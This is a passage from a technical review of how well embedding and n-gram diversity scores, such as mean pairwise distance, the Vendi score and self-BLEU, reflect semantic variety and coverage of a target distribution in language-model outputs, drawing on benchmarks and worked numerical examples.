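- Disparity is how different the categories are. Fifty categories first come from 10 broad groups, and in the last dataset each comes from a group of its own.

Every dataset has 10,000 items. One version uses simulated vectors scattered around centres that Su and colleagues placed. The other uses Wikipedia sentences embedded with MiniLM, with article topics as the categories and broader subject areas as the groups. For each measure, they calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the true order of the five datasets, and averaged it over five random constructions.

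No measure responded to one component alone, so a higher score could come from more categories, a more even distribution or categories that are further apart. On simulated vectors, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 with every component, with little variation between constructions. No measure did so on Wikipedia text. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on simulated vectors, but its average correlation fell by about half on text. This may be partly because D rises slowly as modes are added. By its formula, going from 10 to 50 perpendicular modes raises the score only from 0.90 to 0.98, and extra topics from the same subject areas should raise it even less, so small irregularities in real text can hide the change.

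Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. Graph Entropy did best on text, with an average correlation of 0.88 over the three components, compared to 0.77 for the Vendi score. Graph Entropy divides each text's distances to all the others by their total, computes the entropy of the result, and adds up these entropies over all the texts.

Moving Graph Entropy straight from the benchmark to the evaluation of samplers would be a mistake. It divides the distances by their total, so it depends on how even they are, not how large. Ten paraphrases that are all 0.05 apart get the maximum score, and so do ten unrelated texts that are all 1.0 apart. This problem would hardly show up on EmbDivBench, because even its narrowest datasets span ten categories from ten different groups. Graph Entropy also ranks the five loose modes in the earlier example above the ten tight ones, assuming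 all pairs within a mode are equally far apart.

The size of the benchmark's datasets is another obstacle. Ten thousand items suit someone choosing training data, but Wang and colleagues' pilot experiment used ten outputs per prompt. Cluster Inertia, one of the better measures on text, sorts items into 200 clusters in the benchmark's settings, which is impossible with ten outputs. Su and colleagues also tested only whether each measure put the datasets in the right order, so we can't infer from a correlation of 0.88 how large a change in score matters.

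The Wikipedia topics are a rough stand-in for meaning. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not support their assigned topic. For example, a sentence about where an inventor studied electronics was assigned to "Prisons" because he had invented the hand-held metal detector. This mislabelling was about equally common at all five levels of each component, so it probably weakened the correlations without favouring one end of the scale. The benchmark also puts two sentences on the same topic in one category even if they make entirely different claims.

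Some alternatives are better at detecting separate modes but don't reflect how often each occurs. To measure disparity, Su and colleagues recommend adding up the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the texts. If ten perpendicular modes have no internal variation, the tree has nine links of length 1 between modes, and all its other links have length zero. A mode that supplies one text in a thousand thus adds as much as a mode that supplies half of them. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) propose a score that, in its basic form, is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in this tree. They argue that entropy and pairwise summaries are poor at distinguishing clusters of near-duplicates from broader variety, and they consider it desirable that adding an exact duplicate leaves their score unchanged. That makes sense for finding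 redundant training data, but coverage depends on how often a sampler produces each mode, and repeated answers are part of the evidence for that.

### The choice of encoder

All these formulas use distances that the encoder determines. In the pet suggestions from the discussion of distinct-n, Set 1 recommends a cat in four different wordings, and Set 2 recommends four animals in one template. An encoder that responded only to meaning would place the texts in Set 1 very close together and those in Set 2 further apart, while one that responded only to style would do roughly the opposite. Real encoders respond to both. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* cites evidence that embeddings carry shallow features of a sentence and its syntax as well as its meaning. Only human judgements can show how much each contributes to a particular score.

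Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia tests with three other encoders. With an encoder trained to represent style, the measures could not track differences in topic. Results from two large encoders trained for meaning, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct, mostly supported the original findings, but some measures performed differently. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, the original encoder, and reasonable on both with Qwen3. With E5 it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. A conclusion that one sampler is more diverse than another should therefore be checked with more than one encoder.

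Encoders also differ in how much of the available space they use. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early language models. The average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. This crowding is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone.

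Sentence vectors can also lie close together. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of around 0.99 for mean-pooled BERT embeddings, so even unrelated texts have a mean pairwise distance of only about 0.01. Ten texts whose pairwise cosines are all 0.99 have a Vendi score of just 1.07 out of a possible 10. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts the average similarity of random words from his measures, and people who evaluate samplers could similarly report the score of unrelated texts under the same encoder.

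Researchers disagree about the shape of the embeddings behind these high averages. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate the cosine between any two tokens. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that anisotropic embeddings need not form a narrow cone, and reports much lower average cosines than earlier work. It notes that it sampled 250,000 pairs, while an earlier study sampled as few as 1,000. But sample size probably doesn't explain a large gap, since 1,000 independent pairs give an average cosine with a standard error of at most about 0.03. The shape makes no difference to mean pairwise distance, because a high average cosine means a long average vector whatever the cause.

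Trying to fix the score by subtracting the batch's average vector from every embedding before computing the cosines makes it useless as a measure of diversity. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that, if the centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(n−1) for any set. Mean pairwise distance is then n/(n−1), or 1.11 for every batch of ten, whether the texts are paraphrases or have nothing in common. Subtracting the average of a large outside collection avoids this problem, because the batch can still differ from that average.

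Mean pooling can also make the score depend on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token vector as a shared direction plus random noise. Averaging more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves the shared direction, so longer texts look more alike. For two texts of L tokens each, their approximation gives an expected distance of

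ρ / (L + ρ)

where ρ is the ratio of the noise's squared length to the shared direction's. In their simulation with random vectors, ρ is about 41. With that value, the expected distance is 0.67 for texts of 20 tokens and 0.29 for texts of 100, although none of the vectors carry any meaning. Real tokens are not independent, but the effect appears in practice. Using internal vectors from the language model Mistral-7B, Mitra and Kumar found that the ratio of the two texts' lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

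The problem may be smaller for dedicated sentence encoders, whose training often spreads the vectors out. Mitra and Kumar found almost no length effect when they mean-pooled vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. However, they compared captions with a single image of random noise, so their result is weak evidence about comparing texts with each other. Someone comparing two samplers whose replies differ in length can check for the problem by cutting the replies to a common length before embedding them and seeing whether the ranking changes.

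## Do the scores track differences in meaning?

The first step in inferring coverage from a high score is to assume that the score reflects variety of meaning. Researchers test this assumption by building sets of texts whose variety they already know and checking whether the scores rank them correctly. Embedding scores rank sets of short everyday sentences much better than n-gram scores do, but they are no better on mathematical solutions. Both kinds of score have trouble when the differences are subtle.

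### Temperature and content

Most of this work starts from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), which distinguishes form diversity (variation in how something is said) from content diversity (variation in what is said). Tevet and Berant used three tasks: writing the last sentence of a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a line of film dialogue from its first three words.

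Their first test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. They generated sets of ten answers at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and computed the rank correlation between each score and the temperature.

In the second test, crowdworkers wrote five answers to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times. They tried to vary the wording in both cases. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set with varied content includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a rephrased set has five ways of saying that not much happened. Each task had 100 sets of each kind, and other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

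| Test | Score | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature | Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Temperature | Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content | Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content | Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content | Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n here is an average over n from 1 to 5. The score based on Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, ranks sets exactly as mean pairwise distance would.

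The content correlations look lower than they should, because the test has only two kinds of set. If A is the chance that a random varied set scores higher than a random rephrased one, the correlation is

ρ = (√3/2)·(2A − 1)

assuming equal numbers of each kind and no ties. Perfect separation therefore gives about 0.87, not 1. By this formula, distinct-n ranks a random pair of sets correctly about 83% of the time for story endings and 70% for the other two tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The embedding score gets 94%, 84% and 89%, and human ratings get 99%, 86% and 95%. So distinct-n carries some information about content, and mean pairwise distance carries a good deal more.

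In the temperature test the order is reversed, and distinct-n correlates with temperature more strongly than either the embedding score or the human ratings. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content, but their follow-up weakens this argument. When workers compared two sets directly instead of rating one at a time, their judgements correlated with the difference in temperature at 0.87 to 0.89, about the same as distinct-n. The single ratings may have correlated less only because a five-point scale is hard to use consistently.

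A more basic problem with the temperature test is that, as *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out, its sets can contain duplicates, so the low-diversity sets may lack variety in both wording and meaning. In one example, at temperature 0.25, four of the five endings shown for a story about a fire are "It was a fire". A score that only detects repeated sentences would correctly rank such a set as low in diversity.

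Researchers still use temperature to test diversity scores. In 2026, Ba and colleagues tested their own score, the Vendi score and two others on this data and on human ratings. The rated sets also came from a model run at different temperatures, so a duplicate detector would probably do well on the ratings too. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, report temperature results only for comparison with earlier work, and say they do not believe temperature labels correspond to meaningful diversity.

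### Removing the help from wording

Distinct-n detects differences in content better than chance because five different answers tend to share fewer words than five rephrasings of one answer, even when the writer tries to vary the wording in both cases. Tevet and Berant note that it is easy to vary form without varying content, but almost impossible to do the opposite.

Embedding scores might also succeed only because of differences in wording. To test this, Tevet and Berant collected a larger benchmark of about 6,000 sets, called McDiv, and selected about 3,000 for which distinct-n can't reliably tell varied sets from rephrased ones, because both kinds have nearly the same distribution of scores. To select them, they sorted the full benchmark by distinct-n, divided the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. For example, a group with 35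 varied sets and five rephrased ones could supply at most five of each.

| Score | All of McDiv | Subset with form neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.53, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.60, 0.56, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.35 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.75, 0.68, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.73 |

Each cell lists story endings, replies and completions in that order. The zeros for distinct-n follow from how Tevet and Berant chose the subset, so they are not further evidence against distinct-n. Sentence-BERT keeps most of its correlation, so it must respond to something about content that word counts miss, though some of its success on the full benchmark comes from wording. BERTScore, which also uses a neural network but compares two texts token by token, loses much more. On a random sample of 200 sets per task from the subset, human ratings were still ahead of Sentence-BERT by about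 0.1.

Sentence-BERT still does surprisingly well on the McDiv benchmark. Khoriaty and colleagues tried a new score based on how well a language model can predict one answer after reading the others. On the McDiv task where the new score did best, it classified 84.6% of the sets correctly with the best possible cutoff, compared to 89.7% for Sentence-BERT.

Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the neutralised subset. The rephrased sets tend to repeat specific, dramatic endings, and a language model assigns these lower probability than a typical answer in a varied set, so the two kinds of set differ in more than their variety. This is mainly a problem for scores built from a model's probabilities, including Khoriaty and colleagues' own. It is unclear how much it affects embedding distances.

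### Paraphrases and nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, ran a similar test on text written by language models. As in their earlier work, the task was to write sentences using given concepts. Three models each wrote four sentences for each of 1,497 sets of concepts. The researchers then had the models replace some of the sentences with paraphrases of others. They also made three kinds of sets of bad sentences: grammatical nonsense, sentences with shuffled nouns and pronouns, and sentences with all their words shuffled.

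These are the average scores for the sets made with GPT-4-turbo, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Self-BLEU is subtracted from 1, so higher means more diverse in every column.

| Set | 1 − self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four original sentences | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Three originals, one paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Two originals, one paraphrase of each | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
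| Two originals, two paraphrases of one | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Nonsense | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| All words shuffled | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Replacing half the sentences with paraphrases lowers mean pairwise distance by a quarter to a third but hardly changes distinct-4. Zhang and colleagues write that every metric falls as the number of paraphrases increases, but the entropy of word pairs, another n-gram score, rises slightly when half the sentences are paraphrases. This may be because the paraphrases made the sentences longer.

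In most cases, the bad sets score at least as high as the originals, so both kinds of score can be high for text that nobody wants. Shuffling all the words removes nearly every repeated n-gram and raises both n-gram scores close to their maximum, but it barely changes mean pairwise distance. Grammatical nonsense raises mean pairwise distance by more than half and leaves the n-gram scores about the same.

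The embedding score may not be wrong about the nonsense. In one of these sets, a frisbee throws a dog into the sky in one sentence and a dog hosts a party in another. These sentences differ in meaning more than four ordinary accounts of a dog catching a frisbee do, but they aren't acceptable answers. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking that texts meet a basic standard of quality before measuring their semantic diversity, because noisy or irrelevant text can also raise it.

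For a finer comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each set's diversity from 1 to 5. They then counted how often each score ranked two sets in the same order as GPT-4o's ratings, comparing good sets only with good sets and bad sets only with bad sets. The ranges span the results for the three models that wrote the sentences.

| Score | Agreement on good sets | Agreement on bad sets |
|---|---|---|
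| Self-BLEU | 67–74% | 28–40% |
| Distinct-4 | 56–62% | 66–79% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72–74% | 70–87% |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 73–78% | 70–88% |

With good and bad sets combined, self-BLEU agrees with GPT-4o only 48% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It does decently on the good sets, which matter more for comparing two fluent models. There it is close behind mean pairwise distance, and slightly ahead of it for GPT-4-turbo. It fails only on the bad sets, probably because it ranks shuffled words above grammatical nonsense and GPT-4o does the reverse.

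The advantage of embeddings also depends on the task. When models had to explain why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 77% of the time and mean pairwise distance 76%. When models had to describe different relationships between two concepts, self-BLEU agreed 60% of the time and mean pairwise distance 67%.

These percentages depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which are uncertain. On 70 pairs of good sets, GPT-4o agreed with five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Nobody checked its ratings of the bad sets against human ratings, and it was instructed that diversity should not come at the expense of common sense. Zhang and colleagues also dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings, which probably made the test easier for every score.

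### Different methods in mathematics

Many recent methods for preserving diversity target mathematical reasoning, where the natural modes are different ways of solving a problem. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

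The researchers collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 competition-style problems, with two same-method pairs and two different-method pairs for each problem. Two annotators judged each pair and agreed on 80% of them, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance. People evidently find it hard to say what counts as a different method in those areas.

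Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with two distances, one based on shared word pairs and one on the cosine between embeddings. Both distances sometimes rated solutions that people had labeled as similar as far apart, and solutions labeled as different as close together. In one example, two solutions use the same property of a quadratic equation but arrange the algebra differently, while a third uses another method with similar notation. Both distances put the two same-method solutions further apart than a pair that used different methods.

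Lee and colleagues identify two causes. The first is rewording. They had a model rewrite solutions without changing the method, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Local changes like this made same-method pairs further apart than different-method pairs on both distances. Changing the whole presentation as well made little further difference. The result shows that ordinary rewording can affect the distances more than changing the method does. It does not show that same-method solutions are usually further apart, because the different-method pairs were in their original wording.

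The second cause is that correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text. They restate the same conditions, use the same symbols and end with the same answer. Lee and colleagues found that, for the median problem, a word in one correct solution appeared on average in 61% of all the correct solutions. On problems with more overlap than this, both distances were much worse at separating methods. The size of this effect is uncertain because there are only ten or so problems on each side of the median. The mechanism is plausible, though, because if most of the text is the same whatever the method, the part that differs has little influence on the vector for the whole solution.

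### One method or several

For a larger test, Lee and colleagues took correct solutions from three base models and had GPT-5.2 group those for each problem by method, keeping only problems with at least three workable methods. They then built pairs of four-solution sets, with one set using one more method than the other, and counted how often each score ranked the pair correctly. The scores were distances based on word pairs and embeddings, self-BLEU, and two scores designed for mathematics.

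All the scores did well at distinguishing one method from two. This counts in their favour, because people worry most about a model collapsing onto a single method. Accuracy dropped substantially for two methods against three and for three against four. The same happened with four other encoders, two for general text and two for code, and on a harder set of olympiad problems.

Some of this drop comes from averaging over pairs, although Lee and colleagues attribute it to the distances themselves. The table shows how many of the six pairs in a set of four solutions use different methods when the solutions are spread as evenly as possible across the methods.

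| Comparison | Fewer methods | More methods | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| Two methods or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Three methods or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

If different-method pairs are further apart than same-method pairs by some fixed amount on average, the expected gap in mean pairwise distance is four times larger in the first comparison than in the other two, so noise that hardly matters in the first can hide the difference in the others. A better encoder would reduce the noise, but the expected gap in those two comparisons would still be only a quarter as large as in the first.

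Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs of solutions, which avoids the averaging. The distances ranked different-method pairs above same-method pairs about as reliably as in the easiest set comparison. Embedding distance was the weakest for all three models, and word-pair overlap was the strongest for two of them. Sentence-BERT's advantage on story endings and replies therefore doesn't carry over to this task, even with much newer encoders, possibly because all solutions to a problem share a topic and encoders are good at representing topics.

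GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It got 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs right, but only six of the 16 disputed ones. It is therefore reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones, and the comparisons between three and four methods probably involve more borderline cases. Repeating the analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge gave the same overall conclusions.

### How far the tests reach

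These experiments support limited inferences from scores to meaning. When two batches contain fluent answers of similar length, the one with a much higher embedding score probably has more varied content, at least for short everyday texts. A high distinct-n or a low self-BLEU is weaker evidence of variety. A small difference in any of the scores shows little about content, because rewording alone could produce it. None of the results shows how to convert a score into a number of different answers.

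Each set has only four, five or ten texts. In pilot studies, Tevet and Berant found that people struggle to judge the diversity of more than ten answers and give low ratings to varied sets of poor quality. Su and colleagues, who built EmbDivBench partly to get around such problems, add that human judgements are expensive. Small sets are realistic for evaluations that draw ten outputs per prompt, but they don't show how the scores behave with hundreds of texts.

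Using models instead of people as judges allows larger tests, but a score may do well because it makes the same errors as the judge. Khoriaty and colleagues raise this concern about another benchmark, whose labels come from a classifier that is right 79% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with people at about the same rate in the commonsense test.

The range of tasks is also narrow. It covers single sentences and mathematical solutions but not essays, advice or long stories, where texts can differ in many ways at once. The pools do suit the question of coverage, though, since McDiv concerns several answers to one prompt, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes.

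None of the labelled sets compares a model before and after alignment. Alignment can change style and content at the same time. If it makes a model's wording more uniform without changing what the model says, the n-gram scores will fall, and an embedding score may fall too if the encoder responds to style. These lower scores can be mistaken for a loss of variety in meaning. Rewording can also hide a real loss.

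## Why a high score is compatible with missing and spurious modes

Suppose an ideal encoder placed texts exactly as far apart as their meanings differ. Mean pairwise distance would then measure variety of meaning perfectly, but a high score would still not be evidence of coverage. The examples below have no variation within modes, to keep the arithmetic simple, though such variation can hide a lost mode by itself.

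### A score with no target in it

All the diversity scores discussed so far are reference-free, meaning they are computed only from the sampler's output. A sampler q therefore gets the same score for every target p, even though its coverage can range from perfect, when p is identical to q, to zero, when p and q have no texts in common. For example, a sampler that suggests fifty different meat dishes gets the same score whether the user asked for a dinner with meat or a vegetarian one.

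Designers of these scores often intend them to be independent of a reference distribution. Friedman and Dieng describe the Vendi score as measuring a set's intrinsic diversity, not its relation to a reference distribution, and recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) lists independence from the training data among the properties a good diversity metric should have. By the paper's standard, an image generator that produces a large variety of unrealistic images deserves a high diversity score.

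*Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) compares a generated set of ordinary elephant pictures with a generated set of elephants in various colours. The Vendi score and a related score called RKE were higher for the coloured set, but three scores that compare the pictures with photographs of Indian elephants did not show higher diversity. The paper uses this result to argue for reference-free scores, since the coloured set looks more varied to a person. But someone who wanted realistic elephants would regard the blue and pink ones as spurious modes, and the Vendi score is higher for the coloured set whichever kind of elephant the person wanted.

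### Comparing the score with the target's own

One possible fix is to compute the same score for the target and compare the two. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) does this with the Vendi and RKE scores, and finds that generated samples consistently score lower than the real data. If the batches are the same size and the gap is larger than sampling noise, this shows that the generators don't match the data, because identical distributions have identical expected scores.

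The size of the gap between the two scores also gives a minimum for the mismatch between p and q. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, measures how much probability is in the wrong place. If it equals δ, we can pair each draw from p with a draw from q so that the two texts are the same with probability 1 − δ. Mean pairwise distance uses two draws from each distribution, and both pairs match with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The scores can therefore differ by at most 2δ times the largest distance between any two texts. If that distance is 1, a gap of 0.20 implies a total variation of at least 0.10.

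The inference does not work in reverse. Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner, and the target gives four dishes equal probability. The table compares this target with three samplers. The five dishes in the table are all at distance 1 from one another, and KL divergences are in nats.

| | Target | Near swap | Full swap | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Risotto | 25% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
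| Omelette | 25% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Lentil soup | 25% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Roast chicken | 0% | 24% | 25% | 0% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Vendi score | 4.00 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.02 |

The near-swap sampler almost never suggests lentil soup, and it suggests chicken to vegetarians about a quarter of the time. Its mean pairwise distance is still slightly higher than the target's, because five dishes now appear instead of four. The uneven sampler suggests all four good dishes and no bad ones, but it has the lowest score in the table. Its score is also further from the target's than the near-swap sampler's is, so choosing the sampler with the closest score would select the wrong one.

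A larger batch would not help. With ten texts, the standard error of mean pairwise distance is about 0.07, which hides a difference of 0.005. With a thousand texts, the difference would probably be visible, but readers would naturally conclude that the near-swap sampler is a little more diverse than it needs to be.

The full-swap sampler replaces every lentil soup with a roast chicken, which leaves all the distances between outputs unchanged. Any score computed from those distances, including the Vendi score and the other formulas for embedding spread, is therefore exactly the same before and after the swap.

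The reverse KL of the first two swaps is infinite because the target gives chicken no probability. Go and colleagues discuss targets of this kind, which multiply the base model's probability by 1 for acceptable texts and by 0 for the rest. A reward-tilted target with finite rewards gives some probability to every text the base model can produce. If such a target gave chicken 0.1% and divided the rest equally, the near-swap sampler's reverse KL would be about 1.3 instead of infinite.

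The comparison works better when a sampler makes only one kind of error. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine et al., 2024) uses a reference set of news articles about world affairs and sport. One test set contains only world affairs, so it is missing sport. Another has equal numbers of articles on world affairs, sport, business and science, so half of it is spurious. If the reference set is split equally between its two topics, and articles are at distance 1 when their topics differ and 0 when they match, mean pairwise distance is 0.50 for the reference set, 0 for the set with a missing topic and 0.75 for the set with extra ones. But a set that was half world affairs and half business would also score 0.50, because the missing topic and the spurious one cancel out.

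Le Bronnec and colleagues chose the example to show a weakness in MAUVE, which compares generated texts with a reference set and summarises the difference as one number. The MAUVE scores were almost identical for the set with a missing topic and the set with extra topics. So even a score that uses the reference can fail to show which kind of error a sampler makes, although it does respond to both.

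Another difficulty with aligned language models is that nobody has a ready-made set of texts from the reward-tilted target to score. The base model's score is a poor substitute because alignment is supposed to change the distribution. In the earlier example about a rainy Sunday, a fifth of the base model's answers were picnics, and the target had hardly any. If every pair of different activities is at distance 1, mean pairwise distance is 0.77 for the base model and 0.70 for the target. A sampler that matched the target perfectly would therefore look less diverse than the base model, and a researcher who treated any drop as damage would mistake an intended change for a fault.

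### Rare modes

If a sampler drops a mode of probability ε and keeps the others in proportion, its total variation distance from the target is ε. By the bound above, mean pairwise distance then changes by at most about 2ε times the largest distance. If the mode has a probability of 1% and the largest distance is 1, the change is at most about 0.02.

The change is usually much smaller than the bound. If the target has a hundred equally likely modes, each at distance 1 from the others, its score is 0.99. Dropping one mode lowers the score by about 0.0001, and dropping fifty lowers it only to 0.98. The standard error for a batch of ten texts is about 0.015 to 0.02, so an evaluation of that size probably couldn't detect the loss of half the target.

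Forward KL is infinite if the sampler drops a mode completely, but it can be small if the mode keeps a tiny probability, as it normally does when a language model is sampled without truncation. If a sampler reduces a 1% mode to one in a million, forward KL is only about 0.08. That value is easy to overlook, although a user would have to ask about a million times to get that kind of answer once.

A mode of probability ε is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a small batch can miss the mode, and no scoring formula can fix that.

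| Probability of the mode | Absent from 10 draws | Absent from 100 draws | Absent from 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The absence of a mode with 1% probability from ten outputs is almost no evidence that the sampler has lost it, because a sampler with perfect coverage would also miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing such a mode at least once, and more to estimate its frequency.

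Whether a missing 1% mode matters depends on the purpose. One person who wants a dinner idea will not notice, but a developer whose model answers the same question a million times would leave out about 10,000 answers of that kind. Rare modes can also add up, and in the example with a hundred modes they make up the whole target.

### Invalid text

The tests with nonsense and shuffled sentences showed that useless text can score well. Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that even a model generating random words gets a perfect self-BLEU. Suppose it writes ten texts of 100 words each, drawing every word from a list of 30,000 equally likely ones. About 3% of the words in each text also occur in the other nine, but the chance that a text shares any adjacent word pair with the others is about one in 10,000. Without smoothing, self-BLEU is therefore almost certainly 0.

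*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) notes that the model's entropy ignores quality in the same way. The usual advice is to report quality separately.

Checking quality helps a good deal in the dinner example. Removing the chicken from the near-swap sampler's outputs would leave a mean pairwise distance of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the target, so the score would reflect the missing soup. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) separates quality from diversity by defining validity as the total probability that the model gives to valid responses, and diversity as the effective number of responses within the valid set, divided by a normalising constant. If each dish counts as one response and the effective number is the exponential of the entropy, the near-swap sampler has a validity of 0.76 and a diversity of 3.17 out of 4, or 0.79. The target scores 1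 on both.

These definitions work here because they include information about the target. They require knowing which responses are valid, and the paper also assumes that all valid responses are equally preferred, which makes the ideal distribution uniform. The dinner target is uniform, but most reward-tilted targets are not. For the rainy Sunday, the target gives films, baking, museums and board games probabilities of roughly 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A sampler that matched these probabilities exactly would get a diversity score of only 0.90, while one that gave each activity 25% would get 1.

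A sampler can give only valid answers and have exactly the right diversity score, yet still produce them in the wrong proportions. For example, a sampler might reverse the rainy-Sunday proportions, with films at 10%, baking at 20%, museums at 30% and board games at 40%. All its answers are valid, and its mean pairwise distance of 0.70 and its effective number of activities are the same as for the correct proportions. But its total variation from the correct distribution is 0.40, much larger than for the sampler that recommended chicken to vegetarians.

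### Narrow targets

The opposite problem occurs when the target itself has little variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the usual objective would produce if training solved it perfectly. The answer is the reward-tilted target, and they examine its shape through the ratio of the probabilities of two texts:

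p(x₁)/p(x₂) = a(x₁)/a(x₂) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β )

The constant Z cancels, so the ratio depends only on the base model, the rewards and β.

Suppose the base model considers two texts equally likely, and a reward model rates one 0.1 higher than the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the higher-rated text is e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely in the target, so the target almost never produces the other text. A sampler that produced both equally often would get a better diversity score but badly misrepresent the target.

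The same thing happens to a lesser degree with less extreme settings. If two equally likely modes have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.05, the target gives them 88% and 12%. With the modes at distance 1, the target's mean pairwise distance is 0.21. A sampler that divides its answers evenly scores 0.50, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.38. A sampler that produces the better mode 99% of the time scores 0.02, but its total variation distance is 0.11. The second sampler is therefore closer to the target, even though it looks collapsed.

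This also limits an argument that KL penalties protect diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best distribution under such a penalty gives every output a nonzero probability if the base model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The proof is correct, but nonzero probabilities don't rule out collapse, because nobody will ever see a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³.

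The strength of the penalty, β, can also change which mode dominates. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a mode with reward 0.75 has a log probability under the base model 1.9 higher than that of a mode with reward 1.0. The formula implies that the two are equally likely in the target when β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. Above that value, the lower-reward mode is more likely in the target, and below it, the higher-reward mode is. The trained sampler's dominant mode did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. If these were the only two modes, a perfect sampler's diversity score would peak at about β = 0.13, even though it would cover its target equally well at every β.

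With pass/fail rewards, however, the correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The target is therefore narrow only if the base model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than the others, and lowering β does not change that imbalance.

One experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues doesn't fully support their paper's title. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across various values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single answer. In most, that answer was 1, which was already more likely under the base model. A run that produces only 1s matches its target only if the base model hardly ever wrote 2, and the runs that produced only 2s can't have matched theirs. On the project page for the 2026 version, they call collapse the natural result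 of correctly matching the target. That is a good explanation when rewards differ and β is small, but at least some of these runs collapsed to a distribution that didn't match the target.

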